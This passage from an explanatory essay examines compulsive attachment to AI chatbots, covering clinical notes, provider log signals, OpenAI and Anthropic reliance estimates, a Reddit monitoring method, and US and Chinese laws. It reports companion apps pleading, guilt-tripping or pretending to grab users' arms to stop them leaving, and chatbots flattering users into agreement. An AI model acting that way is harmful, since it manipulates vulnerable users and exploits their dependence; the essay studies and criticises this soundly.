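He may well give two of these answers. Suppose he checks his worries with the chatbot, then stays for another two hours because he enjoys its company, and has twice tried and failed to stop. He would have OCD with reassurance-seeking. He would also have compulsive attachment if he is losing sleep or has lost the group because of those extra hours. Limiting him to one question a night would address the checking but leave him without company in the evenings.

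The clinician could ask him to go back to the group once before the next appointment and notice what happens. If he goes and is glad he did, the group may be able to take over some of what the chatbot does for him. If he means to go but is still typing to the chatbot when the group starts, the clinician has a direct example of the loss of control. If he goes and finds it useless, the group may have stopped helping before he started using the chatbot.

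The clinician should then write down more than "uses ChatGPT", which tells a colleague very little, as Hudon and colleagues point out. A more useful note might be: "Talks to a chatbot from 11 p.m. to 2 a.m. most nights, first to check worries about harming people, then for company. Left support group in September, after the late nights began. Two failed attempts to cut back. Tired at work. No unusual beliefs or suicidal thoughts reported. Will try the group on Thursday. Review in two weeks."

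## What developers can detect and should monitor

To write that note, the clinician had to ask the man when he chats, for how long and since when. The company that runs his chatbot could have looked this up, because its servers record the time of every message. It had evidence of the late nights before he told anyone about them.

Critics of AI companies argue that the provider should act first because it can detect compulsive use before families or doctors do, and because it chose the features that sustain that use. This argument depends on whether those features prolong use, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

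### Features that prolong use

People may be more likely to return to a chatbot that agrees with them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* describes a Stanford experiment in which more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which the researchers had altered to agree less. People who got agreeable replies felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to ask it for advice again, though it isn't known whether they did.

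Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of replies, which can reward agreement. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But when people seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted, they did so less often than average. People choose which conversations to rate, so the rated ones may not be typical. Still, a company that trains on immediate ratings will miss what people think of a conversation later.

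The best evidence concerns goodbyes. The farewell audit mentioned earlier, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), used a language model to play a user who chatted briefly with a companion app and then said it was leaving, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37% of replies put emotional pressure on the user, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Flourish had no advertising or paid extras, so its developer had less to gain from keeping people online.

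The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.2 | 16 |
| A hint that she had one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 |
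| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 |
| Complaining that the user was leaving already | 1.0 | 43 |
| Pleading that she needed the user | 0.9 | 42 |

The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but the longest average stay was about six times the usual one, or roughly a minute and a half. People stayed out of curiosity after the hint, and mostly out of annoyance or politeness after the other tactics, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

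These participants had talked to Jessie for only fifteen minutes. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might find it much harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. In a later experiment, the tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so they may not benefit the company either.

Notifications are the least studied of these features, and there seems to be no published experiment on notifications from companion apps. The case against them rests on an analogy with pleas to stay, which can prolong a session. A message at eleven at night saying "I was just thinking about you" could be as effective at starting one.

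The experiments show that design can lengthen a conversation or make someone want another, but not that it turns an ordinary user into a compulsively attached one. Showing that would take a much longer trial. A company doesn't need that proof to remove pleas to stay from its app.

### What the provider can't see

Companies can fairly reply that their logs cover only one service and not the rest of a person's life. If a woman's use of a companion app falls from four hours a night to none, she may have recovered or moved to a rival app. If her use doubles instead, someone else may be using her account.

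The logs can also look harmless when AI use is having harmful effects. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 625 active ChatGPT users were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. Of these users, 84% used AI mostly for productivity, and a system that searches for declarations of love would not have flagged their conversations. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the other group, and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to AI. They had also spent more time with people, partly because they asked people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

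Chat logs show only part of a user's life, so companies have good reason not to diagnose anyone from them. But relatives also see only part of it, so this is a weaker reason for companies not to check logs for signs of compulsive attachment.

### How OpenAI estimates emotional reliance

According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its trial with MIT. In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimate of how common such attachment is.

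OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from worrying patterns of use. Its main example of the latter is someone who seems exclusively attached to the model to the detriment of their relationships, well-being or obligations. This description is close to compulsive attachment but omits failed attempts to cut back.

OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to what conversations suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT look like and how ChatGPT should respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and OpenAI then measured how often matching conversations occurred in real use. It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this was about 1.2 million people, based on the more than 800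 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

OpenAI warns that the estimate may change materially, because small differences in method can greatly change the result when something is rare. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those mistakes would equal two-thirds of the published figure. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases, but doesn't say how many there were or whether it corrected for them. The system must also miss some people, which would make the true figure higher. The whole-service calculation in the section on questionnaires shows why it would be wrong to treat all 1.2 million users as cases.

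The two percentages suggest that detection is hard because few of these users' messages show signs of attachment. If these users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show signs. If they sent five times as many, which seems plausible, it would be one in 25, and the rest might be about everyday things like recipes and spreadsheets.

A weekly figure also can't show how long the attachment lasts. The same 1.2 million people might appear every week, or a much larger number might each have one bad week after a break-up. The first group would need far more help. OpenAI could find out which is happening by following accounts over several months.

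Clinicians mainly reviewed definitions, wrote model answers and rated ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI doesn't report that any of them interviewed the users its system identified. Its announcement that an update had cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80% therefore describes ChatGPT's behaviour, and the number of dependent users could have stayed the same.

### What OpenAI has published since

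OpenAI now tests new models for emotional reliance before release. The tests use difficult conversations, often very long ones in which an earlier model has already replied badly. They measure how often the new model responds acceptably, and a score of 1 would mean that every reply was acceptable. OpenAI published the first results in an addendum in October 2025 and the next a few weeks later in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

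| Model | October test | November test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | Not tested | 0.945 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Not reported | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Not tested | 0.785 |

The August model, apparently the same one both times, scored much higher in November than in October, so the test or its scoring probably changed. This makes scores from different system cards hard to compare.

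Both GPT-5.1 models scored slightly worse on a test of worst cases than the models they replaced. OpenAI had made GPT-5.1 Instant more conversational, and the added warmth may have made it harder to discourage reliance. Early measurements with real users suggested a decline for the Instant model, with low confidence, but showed an improvement for the Thinking model, with high confidence, despite its lower test score. Testing worst cases evidently can't replace monitoring ordinary use.

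OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. If it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, it should also refuse romantic role-play and not present itself as a substitute for real relationships. ChatGPT encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions. Astra scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance in the tests for under-18s, but OpenAI notes that these scores don't show how often problems occur in normal use.

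In 2025, Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish updated figures within a year so that outsiders could see whether its changes had reduced the harm. More than a year later, there seems to be no newer estimate of how many users are emotionally reliant, although OpenAI has published a series of scores for its models.

### Anthropic's studies and the Reddit monitor

Anthropic has published more detail about severity in a study by Sharma and colleagues. A Claude model rated about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, and researchers checked its ratings against human ones. The signs it rated included attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner, and dependency, such as saying "I can't get through my day without you."

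| Rating | Attachment | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | About 1 in 150 conversations | About 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | About 1 in 450 to 500 | About 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 2,500 |

Severe attachment appeared in about 0.08% of conversations, and attachment of any severity in roughly 1%. A company could truthfully publish either number from the same data.

To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately. They could tell if a user said he couldn't cope without Claude, but not if he had said so every night for months. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards have the same weakness because they mostly work on individual exchanges. It suggests studying patterns in each user's conversations over time.

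An Anthropic study from June 2025 found that 2.9% of Claude conversations met an emotional or psychological need, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. The study left out extreme patterns of use, so it offers little evidence about compulsive attachment. In a later Anthropic sample of about 639,000 conversations, each from a different user, about 38,000 users (6%) asked what they should do in their own lives.

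Outsiders can monitor a chatbot's effects without seeing any private conversations. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, analysed 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, written between December 2022 and November 2025. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, works in four steps:

1. Software sorts the early posts into recurring topics, without anyone choosing the topics in advance.
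2. Researchers pick topics to watch, such as feelings of attachment.
3. Each day, the program compares how often a topic appears with how often it used to appear.
4. It raises an alert when the increase is too large to be a plausible accident. The statistical test allows for daily checking, which would otherwise produce more and more false alarms.

Posts about attachment and about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. A test of PuLSE on the old data shows that it would have raised an alert by October 2024, about six months before GPT-4o's excessive flattery became a public controversy. The timing doesn't prove that GPT-4o caused the rise, because OpenAI had introduced a memory feature at about the same time.

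The two topics together make up only about 3.5% of the posts. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (30%) involved an emotional use of ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the 1.9% of messages about relationships and personal reflection, and suggest that counting messages understates how much such use matters to people. That is probably right, although people write on Reddit when they feel strongly, so users who lost a confidant are probably overrepresented among the complaints.

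PuLSE can show that a problem is growing, but not how many users have it or who they are. This limitation also makes it the least intrusive of the methods here.

### Why the estimates differ so widely

Surveys give much higher figures than companies do. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports one of the highest. Even figures from inside one company can differ widely. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report on a document an OpenAI employee shared with the newspaper.

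| Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | ChatGPT messages that suggest heightened attachment |
| 0.08% | Claude conversations that show severe attachment |
| 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of heightened attachment |
| 1.9% | ChatGPT messages about relationships or personal reflection |
| 2.9% | Claude conversations that meet an emotional or psychological need |
| About 15% | ChatGPT conversations that ask for life advice |
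| 27% | US adult internet users who use AI for social or emotional purposes |
| Nearly a third | Adult users of generative AI who have sought help with mental health or emotions |

The figures differ mostly because the studies count different things. The lowest three measure a possible problem, while the others measure ordinary uses that may do people good. The gap between 0.15% and "nearly a third" is therefore not evidence that OpenAI is hiding something, since the first figure counts people who may be neglecting their families and the second includes people who once asked how to calm down before an interview.

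A survey can also count something a person did once last winter, whereas OpenAI's figure covers a single week. Surveys can pick up feelings that a classifier would miss because people never typed them into the chat. The widow could say in a survey that she dreads evenings without her Replika, though she may never have told the Replika this. Claude and ChatGPT are general-purpose assistants, and the makers of companion apps, where attachment is probably most common, don't seem to have published comparable figures.

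None of these numbers measures compulsive attachment, because none is limited to users who have both formed a bond with the AI and failed to cut back. The rate of compulsive attachment may be higher or lower than 0.15%.

### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Providers must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

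Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required companies to make clear that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and to publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also send the state annual reports on crisis referrals. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, but legislators removed that part.

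Neither state requires companies to look for dependence. The three-hour rules would miss a man who uses his companion app from midnight until two every night. Most attached users don't need the reminder that a chatbot isn't human, because they already know it.

China's July 2026 measures go further by forbidding companies to induce emotional dependence. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, remind people to pause after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction.

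Several Chinese services restricted or retired user-created characters. This is simpler than working out who depends on a character, and it avoids reading people's conversations more closely. But it also takes characters away from people who were using them harmlessly and people who had nobody else.

A duty to assess dependence intrudes on users' privacy, because a company can't judge how attached people are without analysing what they say or do. The rule against obstructing people who want to leave is easier to defend, because an inspector could check it without seeing any user's data, by saying goodbye to an app 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

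### Five signals in the logs

The case for each of the following signals comes from the research on users, patients and gamers in earlier sections. Nobody seems to have tested any of these signals by interviewing the users who show them.

**Night-time use** matters mainly because it takes the place of sleep. If the longest gap between a user's messages has been four hours a day for two weeks, that person has probably not slept much longer than four hours at a stretch. Night-shift workers, new parents, travellers and people with insomnia who would be awake anyway can all trigger false alarms. Anthropic (2026) found that people seek emotional support more often outside the working week, so an intimate conversation on a Saturday night is not unusual. A change from the person's own routine is more informative than the hour itself. The company can detect such a change from timestamps, without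 reading any messages, but a record of when someone sleeps is still sensitive.

**Rising session length** is weaker evidence, because time spent is generally a poor guide and a novelist near a deadline would be flagged every evening. Measuring it intrudes little on users' privacy, and it is adequate for deciding when to suggest a break, but developers should base few other decisions on it.

**Failed attempts to quit** are the best-supported sign of compulsive attachment. A provider can see when someone cancels a subscription and renews it the next day, overrides their own usage limit, or says goodnight at midnight and is still typing at two. De Freitas and colleagues found explicit goodbyes in only 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, but in more than half of very long ones. If the app pleaded with the person to stay, the app is partly responsible for the failure.

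Some people cancel to save money and return when they are paid, so cancelling and returning once is weak evidence of compulsive use. A provider will also miss many attempts to quit, because people may switch services or talk about quitting elsewhere. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) draws partly on a Reddit forum where people discuss compulsive chatbot use and recovery, which no chatbot company's logs would include. Recognising someone who deletes an account and opens another raises a privacy problem, because the company would have to keep data that the person had asked it to erase.

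**Exclusivity statements**, such as "you're the only one I can talk to", are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already look for. They are good evidence of a bond, but don't show whether the person can control their use. Role-play, jokes, song lyrics and accurate descriptions of isolation can all cause false alarms. Of the five signals, this one intrudes most on privacy, because software has to read intimate messages and someone may have to check the results.

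**Distress at interruption** is easy to find after an update, as the protests over Replika and GPT-4o showed. On the ChatGPT forum, 6.6% of posts about companionship also complained of a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0% of posts about therapy. But Lai lists frustration when the tool is unavailable as a feature of purely productive dependence too, so a programmer whose chatbot fails just before a deadline may sound as upset as someone who has lost a friend. This signal is most useful for judging how users as a group react to a change, which a company can do without identifying anyone.

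Several of these signs together would be more convincing than any one alone. If someone has overridden their own usage limit ten times this month, now sleeps four hours a night and says the chatbot is all they have, a harmless explanation such as a novelist's deadline is unlikely. The company could check timestamps and account settings first, and analyse messages only if that check raised concern or the user had agreed.

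### What a provider should do

Developers can make the most useful changes without detecting compulsive attachment. When a user says goodnight, a companion should just say goodnight back. Notifications should be off at night unless the user turns them on, and deleting an account should take no longer than opening one. These changes would help people whom classifiers would miss, and would barely inconvenience contented users.

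When a signal is uncertain, the response should be harmless to someone who has no problem. The chatbot might say, "You said you wanted to stop at midnight. Shall we leave it there?" and then stop. Platformer, whose author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, reported that OpenAI's example of a good answer to an attached user ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier than talking to people. A therapist could reasonably ask that, but when a chatbot asks, it invites the user to keep talking to it.

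If the pattern lasts for weeks, the provider could privately show the person the evidence, such as 19 nights of use past 2 a.m. and six broken limits, and offer a gradual reduction. It should not lock them out, because someone whose only confidant is the chatbot would then face the sudden loss that Kelly and colleagues warn about. Changing or retiring a model can cause the same loss, so the company should give users notice and time to say goodbye.

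Adults should decide for themselves whether anyone else is told about signs of compulsive attachment. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced plans to let adult users name a trusted contact, who would be notified if the user might need support. This is a good model here too, provided that the person chooses the contact in advance and can change their mind. Notifying a husband whom the user had been complaining about could do real damage, particularly if the system was wrong. Teenagers' accounts already have parental controls, with the limits described earlier.

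Immediate danger needs a different response. OpenAI has said that it sends apparent plans to harm others to human reviewers, who may contact the police. It has also said that it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. Chatbots should direct people who may harm themselves to a crisis line. Platformer reports that OpenAI has been exploring easier ways to connect them with a person.

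Companies have put more effort into emergencies such as suicide and self-harm than into dependence. Anthropic's main account of how it protects users' well-being covers suicide, self-harm and flattery. OpenAI has developed summaries that help ChatGPT detect risks that emerge only over time, but uses them for self-harm and harm to others. Emergencies should come first, but compulsive attachment also develops over time, so similar methods might detect it if users consent.

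A provider should not share what it learns about users' attachment with its sales and advertising staff, because the users who can't leave are also the ones who would pay most to stay. It should let users see and correct what it has inferred about them, and delete those inferences after a fixed period.

Providers should also check whether their signals identify compulsive attachment. A company could invite some users its system flags, and some it doesn't, to paid, confidential interviews with independent clinicians. A few hundred interviews would give a first idea of how often the system is wrong, which OpenAI's estimate lacks. Repeating the measurement every six months would show whether the problem was growing.

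Companies already compare versions of a chatbot on different groups of users, and they could test safeguards the same way. For example, when someone reinstalls a role-play app for the fifth time, the app could offer to limit their use. If the company made this offer to a random half of returning users, it would know within a month whether fewer of them were using the app at two in the morning than in the other half.
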